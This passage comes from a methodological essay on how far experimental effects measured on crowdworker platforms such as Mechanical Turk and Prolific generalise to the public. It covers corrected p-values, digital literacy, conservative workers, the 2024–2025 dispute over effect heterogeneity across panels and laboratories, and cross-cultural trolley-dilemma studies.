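| Second savviness experiment, inexperienced | 0.04 | −0.37 | −0.83 | <0.01 | 0.36 |

### The 2019 correction

The table has two columns of p-values because Coppock, while reanalysing the data, found an error in the program that Krupnikov and Levine had used to compare the samples. The error had overstated how reliably the samples differed. Krupnikov and Levine published corrected figures in 2019.

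The error could be large, as in the results for experienced participants in the second savviness experiment. The effect was 0.42 on YouGov (standard error 0.30) and −0.09 among workers (standard error 0.26). The standard error of the gap between two independent estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is about 0.40 here. The gap of 0.50 is 1.25 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of 0.21, but the published p-value was below 0.01. A p-value that low would require the gap to have a standard error below 0.2, which is smaller than that of either estimate alone.

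Before the correction, six of the nine gaps between workers and YouGov members were significant at the 5% level, and afterwards only one was. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with students, the number fell from 14 to five. (Some gaps printed in one of the revised tables don't equal the difference between the estimates beside them, so the second count may be off by one.)

Krupnikov and Levine kept their conclusions about each sample separately. They still hold that the YouGov results fitted the theory, that the crowdworkers' results looked different in the more demanding experiments, and that adult convenience samples may not give replicable results. But they withdrew part of their statistical support and acknowledged that they had less evidence than before that the samples truly differed.

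The conclusions Krupnikov and Levine kept depend heavily on comparing whether effects were significant in each sample. Among inexperienced participants in the second savviness experiment, the effect was significant on YouGov (−0.83) but not among workers (−0.37). Both estimates are in the predicted direction, and chance could easily explain the difference between them. By the same standard, inexperienced students also showed no significant effect in either savviness experiment, although Krupnikov and Levine count only one exception among students.

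In the corrected data, the clearest difference was between students and the two adult samples. In the first experiment, the effect among students was three times as large as in either adult sample, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The effects among crowdworkers and YouGov members were almost identical.

The only remaining difference between workers and YouGov members is in the effect of the news article, which was almost five times as large among workers. The larger share of Democrats among workers can't fully explain this, because the effect was only 0.98 even among YouGov's Democrats, compared with 1.08 among all workers. Independents and Republicans among the workers would have to have reacted differently from those on YouGov, and their estimates lean that way. But even if there were no true differences, nine independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value of 0.02 or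 lower about one time in six. The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment, but it is too weak to support a general conclusion about workers.

In *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, Coppock reports a correlation of 0.41 between worker and YouGov effects, but this figure has a similar weakness. The corrected tables contain only nine worker–YouGov pairs, some of them overlapping. If all nine were independent, the 95% interval would be about −0.35 to 0.84. The estimates are also so imprecise that, by a rough calculation from their standard errors, they would correlate at only about 0.6 even if the true effects were exactly the same among workers and YouGov members. Real differences between the samples may explain some of the gap between 0.41 and the correlations of 0.75 and 0.85 in the larger comparisons, but much of it is probably noise.

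### Older people and digital literacy

In social media research, the moderator is easier to identify. Older people use and respond to social media differently from younger people, but many experiments in the field have included too few of them to detect this. In *Accessibility and Generalizability* (2021), Munger, Gopal and colleagues repeated two experiments with participants of more varied ages. The experiments concerned online social cues, according to *Replications of Experiments on Online Social Cues* (2020), a notice inviting researchers to forecast the results. Munger's team also added a standard set of questions measuring digital literacy, roughly how well someone understands and can use the internet.

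In one of the two experiments, the treatment effect varied significantly with both age and digital literacy. Munger and colleagues conclude that researchers should not recruit on Mechanical Turk if they suspect this kind of variation, and that anyone studying the effects of digital media should suspect it.

The evidence for that advice is indirect, because variation in the effect within a sample doesn't show how far off the average on Mechanical Turk would be. The second experiment gave no evidence of such variation. The two significant results in the first are not independent, because age and digital literacy are strongly correlated. Still, the selection formula predicts that a crowdworker sample will fail in this way, since the trait that changes the effect also determines who joins.

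Digital literacy is a moderator that is particularly hard to adjust for. Munger, Luca and colleagues report that every participant recruited on Mechanical Turk was above a level of digital literacy that many internet users don't reach. Very few were over 65. If a misleading cue raised the share of people who click on a story by 10 percentage points among the least skilled fifth of users and by 2 points among everyone else, the average effect would be 3.6 points, but a sample without any of the least skilled would give 2. Weighting can't correct this, because the sample has no one from that group.

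Weighting by age would make a few older crowdworkers, all comfortable online, represent many older people who aren't. Munger, Luca and colleagues recommend recruiting people with a wider range of skills through Facebook advertisements, but warn that research with older adults can raise new ethical concerns.

### Conservatives who join Mechanical Turk

Dan Kahan, who studies how political identity affects people's views of risk, had made a similar argument about conservatives in July 2013, in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Fooled twice, shame on who?*. Kahan accepted that almost any sample will do for studying a psychological process that works the same way in everyone, but objected to using Mechanical Turk to study ideologically motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it suits their political side.

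Kahan cited a crowdworker sample that was 53% liberal and 25% conservative, when national surveys found about 20% liberals and 40% conservatives. Kahan's main concern was that something about the platform put most conservatives off, so the ones who joined were probably unlike the rest. If they were less partisan, for example, they would show less motivated reasoning, and recruiting more of them would fix the sample's proportions but not this difference.

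In support, Kahan cited a 2012 election-day survey in which 73% of workers said they had voted for Barack Obama and 15% for Mitt Romney. If 25% of those workers were conservative, at least two in five conservatives had not voted for Romney. This calculation is only suggestive, because the 25% figure comes from a different sample.

Kahan's other evidence came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the same worker sample that was 53% liberal, conservatives scored lower than liberals. Kahan had found no such relationship in several national samples. However, Kahan also complained that workers saw the test repeatedly and discussed the answers in online forums, which would distort their scores whatever their politics. In a later exchange with readers, Kahan allowed that this exposure might be what made the conservatives look abnormal.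 (Workers discussed the trolley problem in the same forums, and Kahan guessed that this was bad for those answers too.)

One reader replied that the problem might lie in the national samples. Studies on Mechanical Turk often check whether people are paying attention, while commercial panels reward them for finishing quickly. Careless answers could hide a real relationship between ideology and reflection, and the reader noted that most people in one of Kahan's samples got all three questions wrong. Another reader, who had studied political bias on Mechanical Turk since 2010, reported that conservative and liberal workers were about equally intolerant of their opponents. This is evidence against the idea that conservative workers are too mild to show motivated reasoning, but it doesn't establish that they are as prone to it as conservatives elsewhere.

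A political scientist wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that he had tested mock advertisements for universal access to medicines on Mechanical Turk, then paid for a more representative American sample and found similar results. The post also quotes a reply from Berinsky, who agreed that researchers should worry if they have reason to think a platform's conservatives react differently, but thought that rejecting the platform for every purpose went too far.

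Later research mostly weakens Kahan's argument. Clifford, Jewell and Waggoner compared the personality traits and values associated with ideology in three samples, and found that liberals and conservatives on Mechanical Turk differed from each other in much the same ways as those in the public. Liberal workers were more unusual than conservative workers, and held more characteristically liberal values than liberals in the representative samples. Levay, Freese and Druckman, in *Demographic and Political Composition of MTurk*, found that most of the differences between workers and the public shrank considerably after they controlled for easily measured traits, which makes a hidden difference of the kind Kahan described less likely.

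Neither study tested how people respond to a treatment, and someone with ordinary conservative values can still react unusually to an argument. Coppock and colleagues' comparison of 27 experiments is more direct evidence. Its slope for conservatives was only just distinguishable from 1 and suggests stronger reactions among conservative workers. If those workers were less partisan, as Kahan proposed, they should show weaker motivated reasoning. But most of the experiments did not test motivated reasoning, so his claim remains largely untested. A 2015 post on the Cultural Cognition Project blog cited Krupnikov and Levine's results among the evidence against worker samples, four years before the correction.

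Kahan also worried that some workers were foreigners pretending to be American. The political scientist at Duck of Minerva doubted that many people would go to such trouble for 50 cents. But even a few impostors could matter, because they distort the results for small groups the most. Suppose a sample contains 60 real liberals, 20 real conservatives and 10 impostors, five claiming to be liberal and five conservative. The impostors are 8% of the apparent liberals but 20% of the apparent conservatives. If they answer at random, conservatives will seem to react less than they really do.

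### Telling a real difference from noise

In all these cases, the suspected cause is a trait that strongly affects how people respond and that the platform's members either lack or have in an unusual form. If Republicans are merely scarce, a researcher can correct for this by recruiting more of them or giving each one more weight. Neither method works for people with poor digital skills, because they are absent from the platform, or for conservatives if those who join differ from those who don't.

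Having so few Republicans among the workers also makes a real difference hard to detect. In the news article experiment, the standard error of the workers' effect was 0.30 for Democrats and 0.84 for Republicans. Standard errors fall with the square root of the number of people, so if both groups' answers varied equally, there were about eight Democrats for every Republican. On YouGov, the three party groups had similar standard errors, between 0.50 and 0.59. The workers' estimate for Republicans, 1.57, is the largest of any worker group and the least precise. It may be large because these Republicans were unusual, or by chance because there were few of them.

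The death-panel result on Lucid is also hard to attribute to the participants, because the two tests were six years apart. Chance may explain some of the four differing effects in Mullinix and colleagues' comparison.

Convincing evidence that an effect differs between crowdworkers and the public would need a moderator named in advance and a direct test of the difference, with enough people to detect it. Detecting the difference takes far more people than detecting the effect itself. The difference between two estimated effects has twice the variance of either one, and detecting a difference half the size of the effect requires reducing the variance to a quarter. Each sample must therefore be about eight times as large as one that could just detect the effect. If 500 people are enough to show that an article changes Republicans' minds, showing that it changes Republican crowdworkers' minds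 half as much would take about 4,000 of them and 4,000 Republicans from the public.

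## The same experiment run on many panels and in many laboratories

To measure how much effects usually vary between groups of people, researchers need results from the same experiment on many samples. Comparing two samples can only show whether an effect differs between them. Two 2024 articles in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* used results from many samples, and they seem to disagree. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues found that well-known effects varied a great deal between online panels. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, found that the choice of population usually made little difference, while study design and data analysis made a large one.

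### Five experiments on eleven panels

Krefeld-Schwalb's team ran five preregistered studies with more than 11,000 people from ten online panels and one laboratory panel of students. The online panels included Mechanical Turk, Prolific, several run by firms that mostly serve market researchers, and two Prolific samples matched to the US and UK populations on age, race and gender. Every panel received the same questionnaires.

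Study 1 had 6,438 participants and five experiments. One was the Asian disease problem. Another tested the default effect, the tendency to keep whichever option applies if one does nothing, by varying whether people had to opt in to or out of organ donation. The others tested sunk costs (sticking with something because one has already paid for it), the "less-is-better" effect (valuing a smaller offer more highly when there is nothing to compare it with) and "local warming" (the idea that people worry more about climate change on unusually warm days).

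The table gives the standardised effects that Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues report for the two platforms academics use most. It also gives two traits of each platform's members, in standard deviations from the average participant.

| | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Default effect | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Framing effect (disease problem) | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Attentiveness | −0.23 | 0.25 |
| Experience with the experiments | 1.33 | −0.03 |

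Both effects were in the same direction on both platforms, but the default effect was more than twice as large on Mechanical Turk, and the framing effect was three times as large on Prolific. If about half of all participants chose each option, the framing effects would be very roughly 15 percentage points on Mechanical Turk and 40 to 45 on Prolific. Study 2 repeated the experiments with 1,057 new people and found the same pattern, so the differences between platforms are unlikely to be due to chance.

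*Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* also found a larger framing effect on Prolific. It measured the effect with Cramér's V, which here is close to the difference in shares between the two wordings. V was 0.51 on Prolific, 0.36 on Mechanical Turk and 0.24 on Qualtrics, a commercial supplier. Strictly excluding poor-quality answers raised V on Qualtrics to 0.33 but left the gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk as wide as before. The Mechanical Turk figure amounts to about 35 percentage points, twice what Krefeld-Schwalb's team found there, so the framing effect also varies between studies on the same platform.

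No panel had consistently larger or smaller effects than the rest, so researchers can't correct a panel's results by multiplying all its effects by the same number. Multiplying the Mechanical Turk effects by 1.5, for example, would bring the framing effect closer to the one on Prolific but push the two panels' default effects further apart.

### Four traits that might explain the differences

Krefeld-Schwalb's team proposed four moderators that researchers seldom record. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and the team measured it with tests of numeracy and reasoning. Crystallized intelligence is accumulated knowledge. Study 1 used education as a rough measure of it, and later studies used vocabulary tests. The team measured attentiveness by the time people spent on each experiment, and experience by asking whether they had seen the questions before. Experience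 was bound to be high on Mechanical Turk because, by one estimate, it had only about 7,300 active participants.

The default effect was smaller among more attentive participants and larger among more experienced ones, while the framing effect showed the opposite pattern. Workers on Mechanical Turk were less attentive and far more experienced than people on Prolific, which fits their larger default effect and smaller framing effect. Careless answering usually shrinks the difference between experimental conditions. The default experiment is an exception, plausibly because people who aren't reading leave the preset option in place, which looks the same as a strong reaction to the default.

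To see how much the four traits explained, the team estimated the differences between panels with and without the traits in the model. In Study 1, adding the traits reduced the differences in response level by 58% on average, but the differences in treatment effect by only 29%. The estimated variance of the treatment effects across panels fell by 18%, so most of that variation remained.

In the later studies, which had better measures, the traits accounted for more of the panel differences (63% in Study 3, 68% in Study 4 and 80% in Study 5). These percentages combine levels and contrasts and come from only two or three panels each, so they can't replace the 29%. Response time also has a problem as a measure of attentiveness, because people produce it during the experiment and the treatment itself may change it. If it does, adjusting for response time can distort the estimated effect.

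In Study 4, the four moderators added about 30% to the variance that the model explained, compared with 8% for age, gender and education together and 21% for a short personality test. So a crowdworker sample that matched the census perfectly could still differ from the public in the traits that mattered most in these experiments.

Participants in Study 5 also reported which version of each experiment they had read. Attentive people and people who scored higher on the intelligence measures were better at identifying their version, and experienced people were worse. But the four traits still predicted how people reacted after adjusting for whether they could identify their version, so the panels differed in more than how many members had taken in the treatment.

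### The trolley problem on different platforms

Study 3, which included the trolley problem, used only Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The team collected answers on a Wednesday and a Sunday at three times of day, in case the hour affected who was online. Answers to the trolley problem differed significantly between the two platforms, but the main text of the 2023 preprint doesn't give percentages or specify whether the platforms differed in overall approval or in the gap between the dilemmas. The 63% is also an average over all the tasks in Study 3, including measures of patience, risk-taking and reciprocity, so the share for the trolley problem could be higher or lower.

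*Online panels in social science research* gives the percentages for another pair of sources, Mechanical Turk and Prime Panels. Prime Panels recruits from many commercial panels, and the study divided its members by whether they passed a screening test. The study also reports results for Mechanical Turk workers it classed as naive.

| Sample | Yes in switch | Yes in footbridge | Contrast in points |
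|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 78.2% | 30.5% | 47.7 |
| Mechanical Turk, naive workers | 85.5% | 34.4% | 51.1 |
| Prime Panels, passed screening | 89.3% | 31.4% | 57.9 |
| Prime Panels, failed screening | 79.8% | 37.8% | 42.0 |

In every sample, far more people approved of diverting the trolley than of pushing the man. The difference between the two approval rates was 10 points larger among the Prime Panels members who passed than among the Mechanical Turk workers, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Almost all of the gap came from the switch dilemma, where approval differed by 11 points between the two samples, compared with 1 point in the footbridge dilemma.

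The screening made a clearer difference than the platform did. The contrast was 16 points smaller among people who failed the screening than among people from the same source who passed, and their answers to both dilemmas were closer to 50%, as expected if they read carelessly. The contrast was 3 points larger among naive workers than in the full Mechanical Turk sample, a difference well within chance, so there is little sign here that familiarity with the trolley problem weakened the effect.

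The study treats the size of each contrast as a measure of data quality, assuming that demographic differences between the samples wouldn't change it. That assumption may be right, and it would explain why people who failed the screening had the smallest contrast. But the size of the contrasts can't also serve as evidence that different kinds of people react alike, since the analysis assumes they do.

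### How to measure variation across studies

Ten laboratories that run the same experiment will get ten different estimates even if the true effect is identical everywhere, so we need to work out how much of the spread comes from differences in the true effect. Suppose each estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the ten estimates have a standard deviation of 5. The total variance is 25, and sampling error accounts for 16 of it. The remaining 9 is the variance of the true effects (τ²), so their standard deviation (τ) is 3 points. A random-effects meta-analysis does this calculation while giving more weight to precise estimates.

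Holzmeister's team expresses the result as a ratio:

H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²)

Here σ² is the variance due to sampling error. In the example, H is √(25/16), or 1.25, so a researcher generalizing from one laboratory's result to laboratories in general should widen the margin of error by 25%. If H is 1, the true effects are all the same. By convention, values of about 1.15, 1.41 and 2 mark low, medium and high variation.

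H depends on the size of the studies as well as on how much the true effects vary. If each laboratory in the example recruited four times as many people, the standard error would fall to 2 points and H would rise to 1.8, even though the true effects would vary as much as before, with τ still 3. A reader comparing sets of studies with different sample sizes therefore needs τ as well.

### Variation between populations, designs and analyses

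Holzmeister and colleagues calculated H for 86 sets of results, each of which varied only the population, the experimental design or the analysis. The population sets came from projects in which many laboratories followed one protocol. The design sets came from projects that randomly assigned people from a single pool to different experiments testing the same hypothesis. The analysis sets came from projects in which different analysts tested a hypothesis on the same data.

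| What varied | Sets of results | Papers | Range of H | Median H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 70 | 13 | 1.00 to 3.91 | 1.08 |
| Design | 11 | 2 | 1.92 to 10.44 | 3.36 |
| Analysis | 5 | 3 | 1.72 to 12.69 | 4.08 |

In 19 of the 70 population sets, the estimates varied no more than would be expected by chance, and only four sets had an H above 2. The lowest H for designs was almost 2.

The contrast between populations and designs appears in τ as well as in H. Holzmeister's team could express τ in standard deviations of the answers for all of the design sets and 46 of the population sets. The median was 0.23 for designs and 0.06 for populations. If an effect averages 0.2 and the true effects follow a bell curve, a τ of 0.06 means that the effect would almost never reverse direction in another population, while a τ of 0.23 means that about one design in five would reverse it.

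*Competition and moral behavior* randomly assigned participants among 45 experiments, proposed by research teams, on whether competition changes how morally people behave. Cochran's Q, which would average 44 if the design made no difference, was 161.5 even when every design was analyzed the same way. The other design paper, by Landy and co-workers, tested five hypotheses on moral judgment, negotiation and unconscious attitudes, with 12 or 13 designs for each.

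This kind of variation may explain much of the spread between published trolley results, since the studies worded their questions differently. It also limits what paired comparisons can show. Mullinix and colleagues kept the TESS wording, so agreement between their samples is evidence that one version of an experiment has similar effects in both. Another version might have a different effect in either sample.

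The figures for analysis matter less here because all the analysts worked on observational data, which leaves more choices open than a randomised experiment does. Two outlying estimates also produced the highest value, 12.69. Without them, both that value and the median would be 2.72, according to Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2023) in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, the working paper that preceded the article.

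The working paper also calculated how ignoring such variation affects a study designed to have a 5% risk of a false positive and a 10% risk of missing a real effect. If H is 2 and the researcher treats the result as true of the hypothesis in general, the actual risks are 33% and 26%. By the same calculation, the median H for populations, 1.08, would raise the risk of a false positive only to about 7%.

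### The 2025 exchange

In a February 2025 letter in PNAS, *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson argued that any estimate of variation between populations depends on which populations are included. If the laboratories in a project all recruit similar people, their results will agree whether or not the effect would hold for anyone else. For their own panels, which they had chosen to be different, they calculated H values from 1.7 to 9.6.

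Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) responded in *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*. They largely accepted the theoretical argument and repeated a caveat from their article, that the multi-laboratory projects had mostly sampled Western countries and might understate variation elsewhere, but they objected to the numbers. In their view, Krefeld-Schwalb's team seemed to have picked experiments with large effects, which tend to vary more, and panels likely to disagree. The highest values of H also came from studies with only two samples, too few to estimate how much effects vary in general. Study 3, which used the trolley problem, is one of these, so it can show that Mechanical Turk and Prolific differ but not how much trolley results vary between panels.

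The reply also recalculated H for Study 1 with and without the people who failed at least one of two attention checks. Removing them cut the sample from 6,438 to 4,037.

| Experiment | H, everyone | H, attentive people only |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Framing | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Less-is-better | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Sunk cost | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Local warming | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Holzmeister and colleagues take this as evidence that the panels varied much less than the letter claimed. They complain that Krefeld-Schwalb's team left out both the local-warming result and the analysis without inattentive people. The 2023 preprint does briefly state that local warming failed to replicate and that the other results were robust to dropping people who failed the checks.

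Both sides can be right about inattention, which explains a good part of the variation between panels in the framing effect but not all of it. After the exclusions, the differences between panels were still statistically significant in all four randomised experiments, but they were smaller in three of them. Part of the fall in H is an artefact of the smaller samples, which have more sampling error. If every panel had lost the same share of its members and the true effects had varied as much as before, H for the framing experiment would have fallen from 3.0 to about 2.5. It fell to 1.6, which implies that τ dropped by roughly 40%.

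The local-warming result adds little to the reply's case because the effect was close to zero overall, and an effect that is absent everywhere can't vary. The same problem affects the 70 population sets, many of which tested effects that turned out to be null, as the 2024 article acknowledges. So the choice of experiments probably made variation look too small in one dataset and too large in the other. Krefeld-Schwalb's team was at least open about choosing panels for their differences, which they did to find moderators. That is a sensible way to learn why effects vary, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how much they typically vary.

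### Neither dataset includes the public

Most samples in the multi-laboratory projects were university students. The agreement among these samples is good evidence that an effect found among students in one Western country will appear among students in another. Holzmeister and colleagues themselves doubt that it justifies conclusions about the general population. It is also little evidence about crowdworkers, who differ from the public in other ways, such as their long experience with experiments.

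The panel study tested crowdworkers, but none of its eleven panels was a random sample of a population, so it can't show which platform comes closest to the public. It does show that they aren't all close. The framing effect was 0.31 on Mechanical Turk and 0.96 on Prolific, so, sampling error aside, at least one of the two differed from the public's effect by more than 0.3, about as much as the entire effect on Mechanical Turk. The choice of platform therefore mattered a great deal for the size of this effect, although either platform would have given the right direction if the public reacts in the usual way.

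In the reply, effects were very similar across the three Prolific samples, two of which matched a national population on age, race and gender. This suggests that the platform matters more than its members' demographic traits. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that platforms differ because they screen and pay people differently, which affects how attentive and experienced their members are. If so, results may carry over less well between online platforms than between laboratories. However, even the matched samples consisted of people who had chosen to join Prolific, so people who never joined might react differently.

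## Trolley dilemmas tested across countries

Several large projects have given trolley dilemmas to people in dozens of countries. None set out to compare crowdworkers with the public, but their results are relevant to that comparison. People in Germany and China differ in language, religion, schooling and law, so an effect found in both countries might also be found in both crowdworkers and their compatriots, who differ less from each other. This inference is weaker if the participants were mostly young internet users, because those in Germany and China may resemble each other more than they resemble older people in their own countries.

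### One order of approval in 42 countries

Awad and colleagues collected their answers in ten languages between June 2017 and March 2019. Each visitor to the website saw three dilemmas in random order and said what a man in blue should do. The three were the switch, footbridge and loop dilemmas. In the loop dilemma, the side track curves back towards the five people, and the victim's body stops the trolley, as on the footbridge, but the man only has to flip a switch.

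On average across the 42 countries, 81% of visitors approved of the sacrifice in the switch dilemma, 72% in the loop dilemma and 51% in the footbridge dilemma. The order was the same in every country. Approval levels varied widely, for example between Germany and China, according to a Max Planck Institute press release distributed by the science news service idw.

| Visitors from | Switch | Footbridge | Gap in points |
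|---|---|---|---|
| 42 countries, average | 81% | 51% | 30 |
| Germany | 82% | 49% | 33 |
| China | 58% | 32% | 26 |

German visitors approved of the sacrifice more often than Chinese visitors did, by 24 percentage points in the switch dilemma and 17 in the footbridge dilemma. The drop in approval from switch to footbridge was therefore only 7 points larger among German visitors, a difference that might be due to chance. Awad and colleagues included any country with at least 200 visitors, and a drop estimated from 200 people can have a margin of error of about 9 points.

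In Vietnam, 66% of visitors approved of pushing the man, more than the 58% of Chinese visitors who approved of diverting the trolley. Diverting is therefore reliably more approved of than pushing only when both answers come from the same country.

Among these visitors, the gaps between dilemmas ran in the same direction in every country, but they were not all the same size. Small samples make estimates vary by chance, so if the true gap were the same everywhere, the estimates from the countries with the most visitors should have been the most similar. They were for the gap between the switch and loop dilemmas. For the gap between the loop and footbridge dilemmas, the countries with larger samples differed more from one another, and Awad and colleagues infer that culture strongly influences answers to the footbridge dilemma.

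Approval was also higher in countries with more "relational mobility", meaning that people can easily form new relationships. Across 23 countries, the correlation was 0.67 for the switch dilemma, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. Awad and colleagues suggest that endorsing a sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, which does more harm where friends are hard to replace. The pattern came mostly from Asian countries and, judging by the statistics, only six Asian countries had data. If relational mobility raises approval by similar amounts in all three dilemmas, the gaps between dilemmas stay the same. That would help explain why German and Chinese visitors differed more in their approval levels than in those gaps.

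### The trolley experiments in Many Labs 2

Each of Awad and colleagues' visitors answered every dilemma, so the gaps are differences between the same people's answers to different scenarios. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) compared separate groups of people who had read different stories. They retested 28 published findings, each in about half of their 125 samples, which came from 36 countries and territories. Two of the findings came from Hauser and colleagues' trolley research.

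In the first, 71% of participants considered it permissible to divert the trolley and 17% to push the man. This 54-point gap is smaller than the 78-point gap in the original study. The effect was 1.35 standard deviations, about half the original 2.50.

The second pair of stories removed the use of force. In both, someone flips a switch that sends the trolley onto a looping track, where either the victim's body or a heavy object behind the victim stops it. Approval was 53% when the death was the means of saving the five and 64% when it was a side effect. The gap was 11 points, compared with 16 in the original.

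Together, the two results suggest that the role of the victim's death accounts for only about 11 points of the 54-point gap between the switch and footbridge dilemmas. Most of the gap must come from the use of force, some other feature of the footbridge story, or a combination of features.

Klein and colleagues also measured how much the true effects varied between samples, using their standard deviation, τ. Only one of the 28 effects had a τ above 0.20, and eight others had a τ of about 0.10. If τ were 0.20 for the first trolley effect, the true effect would lie between roughly 0.96 and 1.74 in 95% of samples, so its direction would be the same almost everywhere, but its size could nearly double from one sample to another. That much variation is plausible for this effect because the project found most of its heterogeneity among the largest effects.

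Awad and colleagues break down the project's trolley results for 19 countries. Participants supported sacrifice significantly more in the switch dilemma than in the loop dilemma in 11 countries, where the median sample was 149 people per dilemma. The difference was in the same direction but not significant in six countries with smaller samples, and in the opposite direction but not significant in two countries with a median of 39 people per dilemma. Chance could easily produce those two reversals, because with 39 people per dilemma a true gap of 9 points would appear reversed about one time in six. The larger difference between the loop and footbridge dilemmas was significant in 16 of the 19.

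About 57% of participants said they already knew problems like the first one. The effect was 1.20 among them and 1.47 among the rest. If familiarity causes this difference, a sample of experienced crowdworkers who all knew the problem would underestimate the effect among newcomers by nearly a fifth. But people who know the trolley problem may also differ in education or interests, and familiarity made no detectable difference to the second effect.

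### Physical force and intention

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested force and intention separately in 45 countries. Intention here means that the victim's death is the means of saving the others, not just a side effect. They repeated 2009 experiments by Greene and co-workers, who had found that people object most to a sacrifice that involves both.

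Altogether, 27,502 people completed the survey. Each read one trolley dilemma, rated how acceptable the sacrifice was on a scale from 1 to 9, and then rated a matching dilemma about a speedboat and people drowning at sea. Bago and colleagues grouped the countries into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters, using an earlier classification based on people's moral preferences.

The first study measured the effect of personal force. Some participants read that the bystander could push the man off the footbridge with a pole, and others read that the bystander could use a switch to make him fall. In both versions, the man's death was the means of saving the five.

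The second study combined force and intention in four stories:

| | Death is a side effect | Death is the means |
|---|---|---|
| No personal force | Switch dilemma | Loop dilemma |
| Personal force | The bystander knocks someone off a bridge while running to a switch | Footbridge dilemma |

This design can test for an interaction, meaning whether intention matters more when the bystander also uses force. The next table gives the results for the trolley dilemmas. It shows how many points force and intention each lowered acceptability, with the same effects in standard deviations in brackets.

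| Effect | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal force | 0.85 (0.38) | 1.10 (0.51) | 0.59 (0.29) |
| Intention | 0.99 (0.41) | 1.47 (0.64) | 1.46 (0.70) |
| Intention, nobody excluded | 0.39 (0.17) | 0.89 (0.40) | 0.72 (0.34) |
| Extra effect of intention when force is used | −0.11 | 1.00 | 1.23 |

Personal force lowered acceptability in all three clusters, in both the trolley and speedboat versions. In the trolley version, its effect was nearly twice as large in the Southern cluster as in the Western one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In the speedboat version, the effect was largest in the Eastern cluster, at 1.18 points. Because the ranking of the clusters depended on the story, it is risky to attribute these differences in size to culture.

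Intention also lowered acceptability in every cluster, but this test compared the ordinary switch dilemma in the second study with the version in the first study in which a switch makes the man fall. Bago and colleagues ran the studies one after the other and randomly assigned people only within each study, so participants in the two conditions may have differed in more than the story they read.

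The interaction was the only result that did not clearly replicate everywhere. Bago and colleagues required the data to be at least ten times as likely with the interaction as without it. The Western cluster far exceeded that threshold, the Southern cluster just missed it at 9.4, and the Eastern cluster reached only 0.6. When they included people who already knew such dilemmas, the Southern cluster easily passed and the Eastern cluster rose to 2.9. In the speedboat version, only the Western cluster passed under any of these inclusion rules.

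The Eastern result could reflect a real regional difference or a shortage of participants. Bago and colleagues had planned for 1,800 people per cluster after exclusions, but the Eastern cluster had only 323. Their 89% interval for the extra effect of intention ran from about −0.8 to 0.6 points in the Eastern cluster and from 1.0 to 1.4 in the Western one. The lack of overlap suggests a real difference, but when participants familiar with such dilemmas are included, the Eastern interval becomes 0.1 to 1.3 and overlaps the Western one. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the extra effect is weaker in Eastern countries or universal.

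Bago and colleagues predicted that force and intention would matter more in collectivist cultures. They reasoned that people there feel guilt and shame more strongly and so would object more to using force. They found no strong evidence for the prediction in their planned analyses.

Bago and colleagues excluded 81% of participants from the main analysis, mostly because they already knew such dilemmas, failed an attention check or found the material confusing. Including everyone reduced the effect of intention by 40% to 60%, much as careless answering would. It also changed the comparison between regions. In the Eastern cluster, 19% of participants reported confusion, compared with 9% in the Western cluster, so researchers who excluded no one could mistake poor comprehension for a cultural difference in moral judgment.

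### Societies that gave less weight to intention

The strongest evidence that a moral contrast can differ between populations concerns a more basic effect, the tendency to judge deliberate wrongs more harshly than accidental ones. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested for this effect by interviewing 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or people who grow their own food. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural Western community.

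Each person heard four stories, which could be about hitting someone, poisoning a village well, stealing a bag or breaking a food taboo. In one story the character acted on purpose and in another by accident. The other two did not specify whether the act was deliberate, but gave the character either a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Barrett and colleagues grouped the deliberate and motivated acts as "high intent". For every story, participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the character's reputation, all on five-point scales.

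Across all the societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a one-point harsher rating by five. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and was not significant overall in Yasawa (Fiji) or among the Himba, herders in Namibia. Intent strongly influenced ratings of theft and poisoning in the two Western communities, but had little or no influence in Yasawa or among the Himba and the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania.

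With about 32 people per society, a non-significant result in any one society is weak evidence that intent did not matter there. The statistical model gives a better estimate of how much the effect varies. If effects across societies follow a bell curve, the model implies that intent would multiply the odds by about 1.9 to 14 in 95% of societies, so the effect would rarely reverse direction but would vary widely in size.

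Confusion about the stories probably does not fully explain the Yasawa result. In a separate set of stories, people there judged hitting someone much less harshly if the character was acting in self-defence or needed to reach a bucket to put out a fire. Unlike people in Los Angeles, they did not make the same allowance for insanity or an honest mistake. Barrett and colleagues note that some Pacific societies discourage speculation about other people's reasons, which may be why the character's state of mind counted for less.

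These results don't contradict Bago and colleagues, who asked about a different kind of intention and acknowledge that they did not reach hunter-gatherer societies. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrifice in trolley dilemmas among a horticultural population in Nicaragua, so people in small-scale societies don't necessarily reject it.

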